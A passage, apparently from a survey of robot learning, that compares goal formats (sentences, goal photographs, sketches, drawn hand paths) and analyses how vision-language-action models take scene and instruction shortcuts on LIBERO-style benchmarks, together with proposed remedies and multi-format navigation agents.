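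Only the first kind of scene is ambiguous. If there are three oranges, even a perfect reader of the instruction "put the orange in the drawer" will choose the intended one only a third of the time. The ambiguity doesn't explain why the robot stalled, since a perfect reader would still put one of the oranges in the drawer. "Left apple" is clear to anyone who knows English, and the policy failed because it had not learned such phrases. The test therefore combines a limit of the goal format with a limit of this policy's vocabulary, and a policy with a better command of language should overcome only the second.

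### Cans in the right place, lying down

When the goal was a can standing upright, both picture policies usually put the can in the right place but stopped without standing it up. The sentence policy stood it up without regard to where. The raters therefore judged that the sketch policy had essentially failed at this skill, although its pixel error was lower than the sentence policy's. Pixel error measures the distance between the centres of the objects, so it barely depends on whether a can is standing or lying.

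The sentence policy's behaviour follows directly from its goal, which names the change in orientation but no location. The picture policies' behaviour is harder to explain, because their goals showed both. One difference is that the sentence names the skill, while a picture policy has to infer it by comparing the goal with the current scene. If a can is lying in one place and the goal shows it standing in another, the change in position may outweigh the change in orientation. Moving objects was also common in training. In a closely related version of the data, 337 of the 542 distinct tasks involved moving one object near another, and only 8 involved standing one up.

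Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since only 8 tasks involved knocking objects over and both picture policies could do that. A simple test would be to start with the can lying exactly where it should stand. If the picture policies then stood it up, the change in position must have kept them from doing so before. If they stopped at once, they were probably not treating orientation as part of the goal.

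### How controlled the comparison was

Unlike in most comparisons of goal formats, all three policies learned from the same kind of demonstrations on the same robot, but the goals entered the network differently. RT-1 turns the sentence into numbers that adjust how the network processes the camera images. For the other two policies, the researchers removed this part and stacked the goal picture with the last six camera frames, as in some of the agents that navigate to a photograph. Stacking makes it easy to compare positions, so some of the picture policies' spatial precision may come from the network design.

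The photograph and sketch policies had identical networks, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them, but their training data differed. To prepare the sketch policy for drawings with different amounts of detail, the researchers trained it on a random mixture of line sketches, coloured sketches, edge-detected images and unaltered photographs. The photograph policy saw only photographs. Varied training pictures often make a network less sensitive to irrelevant detail, so the mixture could account for part of the sketch policy's advantage on the crowded table. The researchers could check this by giving the sketch policy photographs as goals in the same crowded scenes. If it did as well with photographs as with sketches, the training mixture would explain the advantage.

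The way the test sketches were made also affected performance. In most tests, a person traced the outlines over the goal photograph, so the sketch kept the photograph's exact positions. When the person drew freehand beside the photograph, the pixel error for moving an object near another rose from 3.49 to 7.21, and ratings fell from nearly 7 to about 4. A user without a picture of the finished scene would have to draw roughly this way. When six people who had not contributed to the training sketches made 30 tracings of five goal photographs, the raters saw no significant drop in performance.

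The sketch policy's own typical failure was to move the wrong object to the right place. The researchers suspect that the sketch generator sometimes added details that the real objects lacked. A line drawing also leaves out colour and texture, so it shows where an object belongs more clearly than which object it is.

### A drawn path as the goal

Sentences, photographs and sketches describe a result and leave the movement to the robot. *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) specifies the movement instead, using as its goal a curve that shows where the robot's hand should go in the camera image.

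They relabelled about 73,000 of the RT-1 demonstrations by projecting the recorded hand positions onto the image and joining them with lines. Circles mark where the gripper closes and opens. The amount of red in the line shows how much of the time has passed, so that the policy can tell the start from the end. A second version also uses green for height. If the hand moves between heights h_min and h_max, the green value at height h is

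(h − h_min) / (h_max − h_min)

For example, if the hand moves between 70 and 110 centimetres, a point at 90 centimetres gets the value 0.5. Without this value, the policy may not be able to tell a hand that moves up from one that moves further away, since both can follow the same line in the image.

The researchers tested the policies on seven skills that were not in the training data, with 64 trials per policy. A person drew the paths on the robot's first camera image.

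| New skill | Sentence | Photograph | Path | Path with height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a container | 0% | 8% | 75% | 75% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 17% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 33% | 17% | 67% | 100% |
| Restock a drawer | 42% | 42% | 92% | 67% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 0% | 17% | 0% | 38% |
| Fold a towel | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Turn an office chair | 17% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
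| All | 17% | 26% | 50% | 67% |

RT-2, a larger sentence policy also trained on pictures and text from the internet, succeeded in 11% of trials. The difference between 11% and 17% could easily be chance, but even with the internet data, RT-2 clearly did worse than the path policies.

Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to how familiar a new goal is in each format. The instruction "Fold towel from bottom right" is unlike any in the training data, but the movement consists of gripping something, carrying it across the table and letting go, and the policy had trained on thousands of similar paths. For the office chair, the closest training paths came from moving one object near another. Many of the other new paths were less similar to any in training, so the policy also had to handle some new movements.

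A path also gives the robot much more help than a sentence does. The person who draws it has already worked out how to fold the towel, and the robot only has to carry out the plan. It is therefore fairer to say that the path policy can carry out plans it is given for new tasks, while the sentence policy has to work out its own.

The way the researchers chose paths also favoured the path policies. For each scene, they tried several drawings on a separately trained copy of the policy with height and kept the first that worked. They did not search for a good wording in the same way. The goal photograph was the last frame of the run that produced the chosen path, so in scenes where no drawing worked, it presumably showed a failed attempt. The photograph policy had the same network as the path policies, so comparing these is cleaner. The gap of 41 points between them is probably too large for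 the selection alone to explain.

The path policy could adjust its grip to how an object was lying as well as follow the line. In another test, the researchers took paths from videos of people's hands and compared the policy with a conventional planner that follows a path exactly. The planner picked up objects in 42% of trials, and the policy whose paths included height did so in 100%. However, the planner was better at opening drawers when a language model wrote the paths (71% against 60%).

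### One newer model, several kinds of command

In these experiments, each goal format had its own policy. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single robot model to follow several kinds of command. They started with a standard dataset of recordings with 38,000 task labels and used other AI models to generate nearly two million commands for the same recordings. For one moment in a recording, the command might be the whole task ("put the carrot in the pot"), the next step ("reach for the carrot"), a movement ("move left"), a point in the image to grasp at, or a list of points for the gripper to follow.

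Every command, including image coordinates, reaches the network as text, so the network and the way it receives the goal stay the same across command types. This avoids the problem that affected the comparison of sentences with pictures. In the terms used for navigation, the points and paths carry the content of coordinates in the format of language.

To compare the kinds of command, a person watched the robot and could issue a new command every two seconds or more. With a free choice, the person got the robot to complete nearly all the tasks. When restricted to one kind, the best choice depended on the task:

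- Points and paths worked best for objects whose names did not occur in the training data. The robot could grasp a strange object but not identify it by name.
- Movements worked best when the task involved spatial relations, and were the most effective single kind overall.
- Naming the whole task or the next step was never the best choice, though it was reliable for familiar parts of a task.

Surprisingly, even commands as vague as "move left" succeeded. Chen and colleagues observed that when the gripper was empty, the robot moved left and down towards an object it could pick up. When the gripper was full, it moved towards a place to put the object down. The model had evidently learned which movements make sense in a scene, and used the command to choose among them. When there were two objects on the left, it could pick up either.

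The result again depends partly on the person's knowledge, because someone who can correct the robot every few seconds provides far more information than a single sentence does, whatever form the commands take. In another experiment, the AI model Gemini 3.0 chose the commands instead. On tasks with several steps, it achieved 84% of the possible progress when it could use most kinds of command and 64% when it could only name the next step. In one of the restricted runs, Gemini repeatedly told the robot to grasp a screw, and the robot picked up corn or a mushroom each time. Gemini identified the mistake but had no other way to indicate the screw.

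Other newer models use goals drawn on the camera image. *Point What You Mean* (2025) puts a box around the target and reports better results than with text alone, particularly in cluttered scenes and with unfamiliar objects. *MolmoAct* (2025) lets the user draw the path of the robot's hand, on the grounds that language is ambiguous about distances and end points.

### Pictures generated from the sentence

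A photograph of the finished scene is hard to obtain before the work is done, so newer systems generate the picture. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that can receive a subgoal image along with its instruction. A separate image generator takes the current camera views and the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and produces pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. These can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which the words leave out. The system replaces the pictures after at most four seconds, so they specify the next stage of the task rather than its end.

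This comparison is useful because the user provides only words in either case. Adding the subgoal images improved performance on instructions with unusual wording, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup. The images were critical when the robot had to take food from the microwave to the fridge, although all its training examples went from the fridge to the microwave. They also helped with folding shirts on one type of robot after training on another. On short new tasks, such as wiping headphones, the robot did about equally well with and without them.

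Any benefit must therefore come either from what the generator had learned from pictures and videos on the internet, or from an image being easier for the robot model to act on. The experiments don't separate these two explanations. Researchers could do so by giving the robot the generator's knowledge as a detailed sentence instead of a picture.

The model also trained much faster with subgoal images, because it only had to work out which movement connects the current image to one from the near future. The researchers included subgoal images in just 25% of the training examples, and often left out the written step in those examples.

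Training a policy on several goal formats can make it worse at following one of them. *DeicticVLA* (2026) describes a policy that accepts a sentence, a highlighted region of the image, or both. A policy trained only on sentences succeeded 70.8% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The policy trained on all the formats together, when given only sentences, succeeded 29.2% and 40% of the time. On a third task the difference was small, 67.5% compared with 62.5%. A highlighted region identifies the object even if the policy doesn't understand its name, so the policy may have relied on the highlighting and learned less from the words.

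## Robot models and the shortcuts they learn from written instructions

A robot arm given its goal only as a sentence can learn to rely on something other than the sentence's meaning. Many such arms now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by further training a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text to connect words with the things they name, on robot demonstrations. Many VLAs also have an action expert, a second network that turns the first network's activity into movements and usually starts without pretraining. A model that can find the butter in a photograph should, in principle, be able to reach for the butter wherever it is on the table.

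The demonstrations rarely require this ability. People usually record one task many times in the same scene, so the scene alone is often enough to guess the instruction. Lin and colleagues point out that a recording can contain thousands of images but typically has a single instruction. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data that found fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique.

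### How much an instruction can add

Information theory limits how much a policy can lose in training by ignoring its instructions. *LangForce* gives a short version of the argument, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give a longer one. Let v be the camera image, l the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(l | v) measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the image is known. For a given image, it is

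H(l | v) = −Σ p(l | v) · log₂ p(l | v)

where the sum runs over all instructions. The training data as a whole have the average of this value over all images. The information that the instruction adds about the action, beyond what the image already provides, can be written in two ways:

I(l; a | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, l) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a)

The last term can't be negative, so

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

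When a policy is trained to give the demonstrated actions a high probability, its lowest possible average loss is H(a | v, l) with the instruction and H(a | v) without it. The difference is I(l; a | v), so ignoring the instruction raises this minimum loss by at most H(l | v).

Suppose every recording in a certain kitchen has the instruction "put the bowl on the stove". The probability of that instruction is 1, so H(l | v) = −1 · log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the blind policy loses nothing. If half the recordings instead have the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer", H(l | v) = −2 · ½ · log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The blind policy has to divide its probability between two movements, so it gives the right one ½ instead of 1, which lowers the log-probability of the right movement by the same 1 bit.

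Most images in the second kitchen don't add this extra loss, because once the arm is above the stove, the image shows which task is under way. If the choice is open only during the first tenth of each recording, the extra loss averages 0.1 bits per image. The blind policy would still do the wrong task half the time, so a large failure can make only a tiny difference in training loss.

Xu and colleagues estimated H(l | v) by training a classifier to predict the instruction from one random frame. The estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, practically zero, for a set of LIBERO tasks with ten instructions. It was 0.072 for their own dataset with 75 instructions, which is still very low, even though every table held four objects that the robot could have picked up.

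The bound shows that a policy loses little by ignoring the words, but not that it will ignore them. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that in such data the instruction also identifies the task almost perfectly. A policy could therefore also fit the demonstrations by using the words to choose a familiar movement and paying little attention to where things are.

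### Robots without instructions

The bound fits the earlier result from *LangForce*, in which a model trained with its instructions masked did almost as well as one trained with them. *LangForce* repeated that test on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. *When Vision Overrides Language* instead tested three models without instructions after they had been trained with them.

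| LIBERO suite | Trained and tested with instructions | Trained and tested without | OpenVLA-OFT, instructions removed after training | π0, removed after training | π0.5, removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

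The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that picks one of them at random would succeed about 10% of the time, and the blind policy succeeded 9.8% of the time.

π0 did poorly without instructions in every suite, even though a policy can do well in three of them without words. Either it had learned to depend on the words anyway, or the empty instruction confused it, as may also have happened to the navigation agents that lost their route instructions.

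High success without a meaningful instruction is ambiguous too. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 modified to strengthen the influence of language still succeeded in 62.5% of attempts overall, with rates of 96.2% in the Object suite and 5.4% in the Goal suite. Doing the familiar task is a reasonable response to "do something", and is a fault only if the robot also does it when asked for a different task.

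### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test reuses the training tasks, with objects shifted too slightly for the eye to notice. Their own benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings.

Three models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO failed almost completely when objects were moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of attempts in the Goal suite after objects were moved. In individual trials, an arm closed its gripper where the salad dressing used to be, and made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

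In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, for instance, fell from 97.1% to 81.5% with reworded instructions, but to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose.

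Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, and made similar changes to other tasks. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot arm tended to go for the original object. This suggests that the model's earlier success did not reflect a good command of language.

They also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and reported a significant drop only in the Long suite. This conflicts with the table above, where the same type of model kept 85.0% in the Long suite and fell to 10.0% in the Goal suite. The table's figures are easier to explain because only the Goal suite uses the same scene for every task.

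Chen and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the correct movement the same from changes that require a new one. A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any rewording test, since its usual movement is still correct. It fails only when the target moves or the instruction names something else. In their tests of π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T-N1.7, every score for new positions or tasks was at least 42 points below the score on the standard test.

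Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorized movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger successor with 42 kinds of change, reports the same patterns but warns that they don't by themselves establish memorization. Newer models still have the problem. The best of the 17 policies tested in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* succeeded in 71.2% of attempts on average when changes were made before the robot started, compared with 97.2% without changes. When only the wording changed, that policy still succeeded in 94.6% of attempts.

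### Two shortcuts with different destinations

A robot arm that returns to an object's old location might be repeating the scene's usual task, or it might be responding to the object's name by going where that object used to be. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities with two goal-swap tests on six vision-language-action models (VLAs). They used five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, in which the arm puts a named grocery item into a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed so they could tell where the arm was heading even if the grasp failed.

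The Position test swaps the named object with another one and keeps the instruction the same. Five of the models went to the object's original location in 796 of 800 attempts and never to the moved object. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. This test can't distinguish between the two shortcuts, because both lead to the same spot.

The Task-paired test keeps the scene from one task but asks for a different object in it. Suppose the scene comes from the soup task, with the soup at place A and milk in the background at place C. In the demonstrations of the milk task, the milk always stood at place B. If the instruction now asks for the milk, the arm should go to C. If it goes to A, it is taking a scene shortcut, repeating the task that belongs to the scene. If it goes to B, it is taking an instruction shortcut, going to the old location it associates with the word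 "milk".

| Model | Attempts | Went to the scene's usual target (A) | Went to the named object's old place (B) | Went to the named object (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining attempts, the gripper closed elsewhere. The first three models mostly took the scene shortcut, while the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference, because all six models almost never reached the requested object.

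The π models did respond to the new instruction, so they would have scored well on a test that only checks whether behaviour changes when the words do. They had in effect learned a coordinate for each name. Like the mouse that ran to the corner where the cheese used to be, they went to a place instead of an object, but in their case the instruction determined which place.

### Cutting the paths from words to movement

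π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object, which suggested that it could still locate a named object in the image. To check this, Zhang and colleagues looked at the network's attention, the weights that determine how much one part of its input draws on another. In π0.5, the patches of the image showing the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention from the object's name as the average patch. In π0, they received only 0.8 times the average. π0.5 apparently had information about where the object was, yet the arm usually went elsewhere.

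The instruction can affect π0.5's movements along two paths. On the grounding path, image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the network that produces movements then reads those patches. The patch showing the butter can convey both that the butter is the target and where it is. On the direct path, the part that produces movements reads the instruction itself.

The researchers blocked each path in turn by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, and repeated the Position test 200 times per condition. They counted reaches more strictly than before, excluding those in two of the five tasks. In these two tasks, the moved object stood in a place that belonged to another task's target, so an arm taking a shortcut could have landed on it by luck. The exclusion reduced the baseline to 29.

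| Path blocked | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding path | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct path | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The last column includes all five tasks, which is why it can exceed the number of reaches.

Blocking the grounding path eliminated all 29 reaches, so π0.5 had been using its information about the object's location. Blocking the direct path more than doubled the number of reaches, so that path had been steering the arm towards the old location.

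General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, since one of the two cuts improved performance. The other cut blocked the grounding path, but the arm still went to the right object in 213 of 250 attempts in the original scenes.

With the direct path blocked, it did so in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Either path is therefore usually enough when the object is in its familiar place, because both lead there. Training on such scenes does little to make the network favor one path over the other, and the standard benchmark can't show which one the network relies on.

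In the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues also gave the image patches the correct instruction and the direct path an instruction for a different object. In 16 of 50 attempts, the arm went to where that other object used to be. It never went there when the direct path carried the correct instruction or no instruction.

The same cuts did not fix the problem in π0. With the direct path blocked, its arm still went to the old location in 198 of 200 attempts. Removing a shortcut doesn't help if the rest of the network can't locate the object.

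The two paths are not perfectly separate, because the words that the direct path uses already contain information from the image, and image patches can also contain information about an object's usual place. All of these experiments used simulations of one type of robot arm.

### Strengthening one path and weakening the other

The cuts led to a correction that needs no further training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in several small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues compute this velocity three times: normally, with the image patches from the main camera unable to read the object names (v₁), and with the direct path blocked (v₂). The differences estimate what each path contributes:

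g = v − v₁ and d = v − v₂

They then replace v with

v′ = v + 5g − d

Suppose positive velocities point towards the moved butter and negative ones towards its old place. The normal velocity is −0.2, so the arm is moving the wrong way. The velocity is −0.5 with the names hidden from the image patches and +0.1 with the direct path blocked. Then g = 0.3 and d = −0.3, so the corrected velocity is −0.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, which moves the arm towards the butter.

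When objects were moved in all ten tasks of the Object suite, this raised the share of attempts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen the factor of 5 partly using tasks and starting states from this same test. On attempts that shared neither, the share that reached the target still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%, so the gain does not depend on that overlap.

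The correction can only amplify what the network has already learned. For the milk, reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. For the barbecue sauce, they didn't increase, because its name drew hardly any more attention to the sauce than other objects' names did. With the correction, π0 made only 6 reaches in 500 attempts.

*When Vision Overrides Language* had proposed a simpler correction, which compares the movement predicted with the whole instruction to the one predicted with no instruction and exaggerates the difference. On that paper's own benchmark, this raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%.

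However, exaggerating the whole instruction also exaggerates the instruction shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to moved objects, reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be. The method suits a policy that uses the words too little, but it can harm one that uses them to retrieve an old location.

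### Ignored words, retrieved movements or lost grounding

Researchers disagree about why vision-language-action models fail to follow new instructions. *LangForce* and *When Vision Overrides Language* attribute the failures mainly to policies that ignore the words and act on the scene. In the second paper's benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of attempts and the scene's usual target in 83.6%. When the usual target was removed from some of the scenes, three models touched the named object in an average of 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%.

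π0.5 also touched the usual target in 65.6% of attempts, which seems to conflict with its instruction shortcut in the Task-paired test. Part of the explanation may be that in LIBERO's Object suite, every target stood at one of just two places during training. The old place of a newly named object is therefore often the place where the scene's usual target stands. Zhang and colleagues chose the five scenes in which the two places differ.

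Chen and colleagues propose that the instruction works like a lookup key that selects a familiar movement, which the arm then adjusts with help from the camera. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5 and labelled what the arm did. The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials, usually the original task and sometimes another task from training. Its movement lost all coherence in only 4%.

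In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot arm reached for the object that was now in the named object's old place, and adjusted its movement to the shift. It was therefore using vision to reach the wrong object more precisely, rather than replaying a fixed path.

They also replaced the internal state that guides π0.5's movements with one computed from another task's instruction and starting image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 controls, but it never completed that task. This shows that the state steers the arm, but it doesn't show that the instruction alone does, because the replacement state also drew on the image.

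A third explanation is that robot training damages the model's ability to connect words with objects. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that an untrained action expert first learns to act on the image alone, and that its learning signals then corrupt the pretrained network. The attention measurements partly support this. In the vision-language model that all three π models started from, attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. After robot training but before training on LIBERO, only π0.5 still showed this pattern, and its developers had blocked the action expert's signals from reaching the pretrained network.

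The action expert can't be the whole cause, because π0-FAST produces its movements without one and also lost the pattern. π0.5 also trained on more varied data, which may have helped it keep the pattern.

In some models the connection evidently survives but has too little influence. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that after the instruction changed, researchers could still recover the new target from the networks' activity, but the arm often went for the old one. This matches the results of the pathway cuts in π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA seem to ignore the words, the π models seem to retrieve locations, and π0 in particular seems to have lost grounding. Even within π0.5, the failures with the soup and the barbecue sauce have different causes. A remedy that works for one model or object may therefore not work for another.

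### Changing the training

The most direct remedy is to add demonstrations in which the shortcut fails, as with the moved coins in CoinRun. Chen and colleagues paired scenes that have the same instruction but require different movements. In simulation, they mirrored a recorded scene and the arm's path, and kept the result if the task still succeeded. They trained on both versions in the same update. π0.5's success rate with exchanged objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot with objects in new positions, successes rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts, with 400 demonstrations in each case.

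The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original training data they used from 25% to 100%, success with new positions or tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the standard test. The added scenes also have to look different to the robot. Mirroring the Object scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, but had no clear visual cue to use instead.

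*LangForce* changes the training objective rather than the data. It adds a reward for internal action representations that make the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. If two instructions fit a scene, a policy that represents the same action for both gets none of this added reward. On four simulated tasks that differed visually from the training data, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

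In 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed training a policy in two stages, first on images and movements without words, then with instructions added. The policy learns what the robot could do in a scene during the first stage, so it can focus on learning which of those actions match the instruction during the second. On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, the policy succeeded in 10% of attempts at new tasks, compared with 1% for π0.5.

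The researchers' method reached 84% on their own pick-and-place benchmark, while the baseline, π0.5, reached 48%. But in *APT*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, π0.5 also reached 84% on a benchmark of this design. Much of the original lead may therefore have come from how they trained the baseline.

*APT* applies the two-stage idea to the action expert and compares several remedies on LIBERO-PRO. Its best version averaged 27% across new positions and new tasks, while *LangForce* averaged 14% and π0.5 averaged 11%. *LangForce* did much better than π0.5 on new tasks in the Spatial suite (48% against 1%) but worse on new positions in the Goal suite (4% against 38%). This suggests that forcing a policy to use its instructions can make it less responsive to the scene, which would replace one shortcut with the other.

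Lin and colleagues instead added training without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, labelled each with a description such as "move upward", and trained a policy on these pairs before or alongside ordinary training. Combining both kinds of training raised success by up to 45 points on real tasks compared with no pretraining, but by only 3.4 points on LIBERO. These tests mostly measure ordinary success, so they don't establish that the policy would follow a new instruction in a familiar scene.

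Zhang and colleagues compared some of the remedies under the same conditions. The table gives success rates, and those for the changed conditions are averages over three LIBERO-PRO suites.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Objects moved | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5, whole instruction amplified | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| π0.5, paths corrected separately | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
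| *APT* | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| *Stable Language Guidance* | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |

The last two policies required extra training and may differ from π0.5 in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each remedy. Even the best of them failed in more than half of the attempts under both changes.

Scores for new instructions also differ greatly between papers. π0.5 succeeded in 29.6% of attempts in Chen and colleagues' tests, but in only about 1% in *APT*. Chen and colleagues had to correct how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the models before they ran their tests. If other groups did not make the same correction, some of the low scores may come from models that never received the new instruction.

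## One agent given several goal formats

Some agents accept goals given as a name, a description or a photograph. Such an agent could convert every goal into a common form and pursue it in the same way, or it could learn a separate strategy for each format within one network. Researchers can investigate which it does by training an agent on one format and testing it on another, or by checking whether joint training on several formats makes an agent better at each of them.

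### Photographs in training, names in the test

The first test needs a representation that pictures and words share. CLIP, the model that guided one of the CoinRun agents, provides one. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned pictures moved the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Closeness here means cosine similarity:

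cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose each embedding had just two numbers: (0.8, 0.6) for a photograph of a sofa, (0.6, 0.8) for the word "sofa" and (−0.6, 0.8) for the word "toilet". The photograph's similarity to "sofa" would be 0.96, and its similarity to "toilet" would be 0. A policy that heads for the sofa when given the photograph's embedding should do much the same when given the embedding of the word "sofa".

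In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues used CLIP's shared embedding space for images and text to train an agent to find objects without giving it any object names during training. Its training goals were the embeddings of photographs taken at random spots in 800 scanned buildings, so nobody had to label anything. In the test, its goal was the embedding of a word such as "sofa" instead.

On a benchmark with six object categories, the agent succeeded in 25.5% of episodes. OVRL, an agent trained on 40,000 human demonstrations of searches for named objects, succeeded in 32.8%. On a benchmark with 21 categories, the figures were 15.3% and 25.3%. OVRL also had a position sensor and learned by imitation instead of reward, so the goal format does not explain the whole gap. Majumdar and colleagues reported the saved version of their agent that did best with names, which slightly inflates its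 success rates and narrows the gap.

The agent's success with goals given as photographs was a poor predictor of its success with goals given as names. Training it in 800 buildings instead of 72 raised its success rate with names from 24.7% to 31.3%, while its success rate with photographs went from 37.8% to 36.9%. Perhaps an agent that has seen few buildings relies on details in the photographs' embeddings that word embeddings lack.

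The researchers also ran an informal goal-swap test in one house, with five runs per instruction from the same starting point. Although the agent had never received a sentence in training, it went to the bathroom and stayed out of the kitchen when asked for a "bathroom sink", and went to the kitchen when asked for "a sink and a stove".

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FloVerse*, later tested the same agent on their own benchmark, where it succeeded in 7.2% of episodes. They attribute this to its training on goals less than 5 metres away, although according to *ZSON*, a third of its training goals were 5 to 10 metres away. The benchmark also fails an agent after 15 collisions, which probably contributed to the low success rate. Under the same rules, the point-goal agent from *DD-PPO* succeeded in less than 19% of episodes, although it had reached nearly all its goals in its original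 tests.

### Adding formats to a finished agent

Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman, in *Zero Experience Required*, worked in the opposite order. They first trained an agent on photographs from scratch, including the network f that encodes the goal. They then froze f and trained a new encoder h for each further format. For a picture x and a goal g in the new format, the training error was

L = 1 − cos(f(x), h(g)) if they match, and L = max(0, cos(f(x), h(g))) if they don't

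For object goals, this took 14,000 pictures and no further navigation. The new encoder then replaced the old one, and the rest of the agent stayed the same. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that *ViNT* also adapts to new kinds of goals by replacing its goal encoder.

The table gives success rates. "Practice" means up to 20 million steps of training on the new goals.

| Goal | New agent, after practice | Photograph agent, no practice | Photograph agent, after practice | Point-goal agent, after practice |
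|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | 8.0% | 11.3% | 21.9% | 13.9% |
| Sketch of the object | 6.7% | 11.4% | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| Sound of the object | 6.6% | 4.4% | 18.0% | 12.9% |
| Room name | 8.9% | 11.2% | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Outlines of a view | 0.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.7% |

The photograph agent had already trained for 500 million steps, so comparing it with a new agent mostly shows the value of that training. The last two columns are more informative about goal formats, because both agents had trained on the same data before they practised. Experience with photographs helped more than experience with coordinates in every row. This makes sense because a point-goal agent never has to recognize anything at its destination.

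Al-Halah and colleagues also noticed that the usual reward lets an agent ignore what a photograph shows. If the goal is a picture of an oven, the agent gets the full reward for stopping nearby, even if it is facing a book on the counter. They therefore added a reward for turning towards the pictured view, and varied the direction the goal photograph faced. Together these changes raised success with photographs from 22.6% to 29.2%, though neither did much alone.

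Majumdar and colleagues object that an agent trained from scratch on photographs may learn to match visual patterns without learning what the objects are. If so, its encoder captures little meaning to connect with the names. With the same small network and buildings that Al-Halah and colleagues used, Majumdar's method succeeded in 15.3% of episodes with named goals, compared with 11.3% for Al-Halah's. But it also did about four percentage points better with photographs, so its advantage with names may partly reflect better navigation.

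### Names, descriptions and photographs in one episode

*GOAT-Bench*, by Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, tests agents that have to switch between goal formats. In each episode, the agent enters an unfamiliar building and receives 5 to 10 goals, one after another. Each goal is a category name, or a description or photograph of a particular object. The agent has a colour camera, a depth camera and position readings. It succeeds at a goal if it stops within a metre of the object in at most 500 actions.

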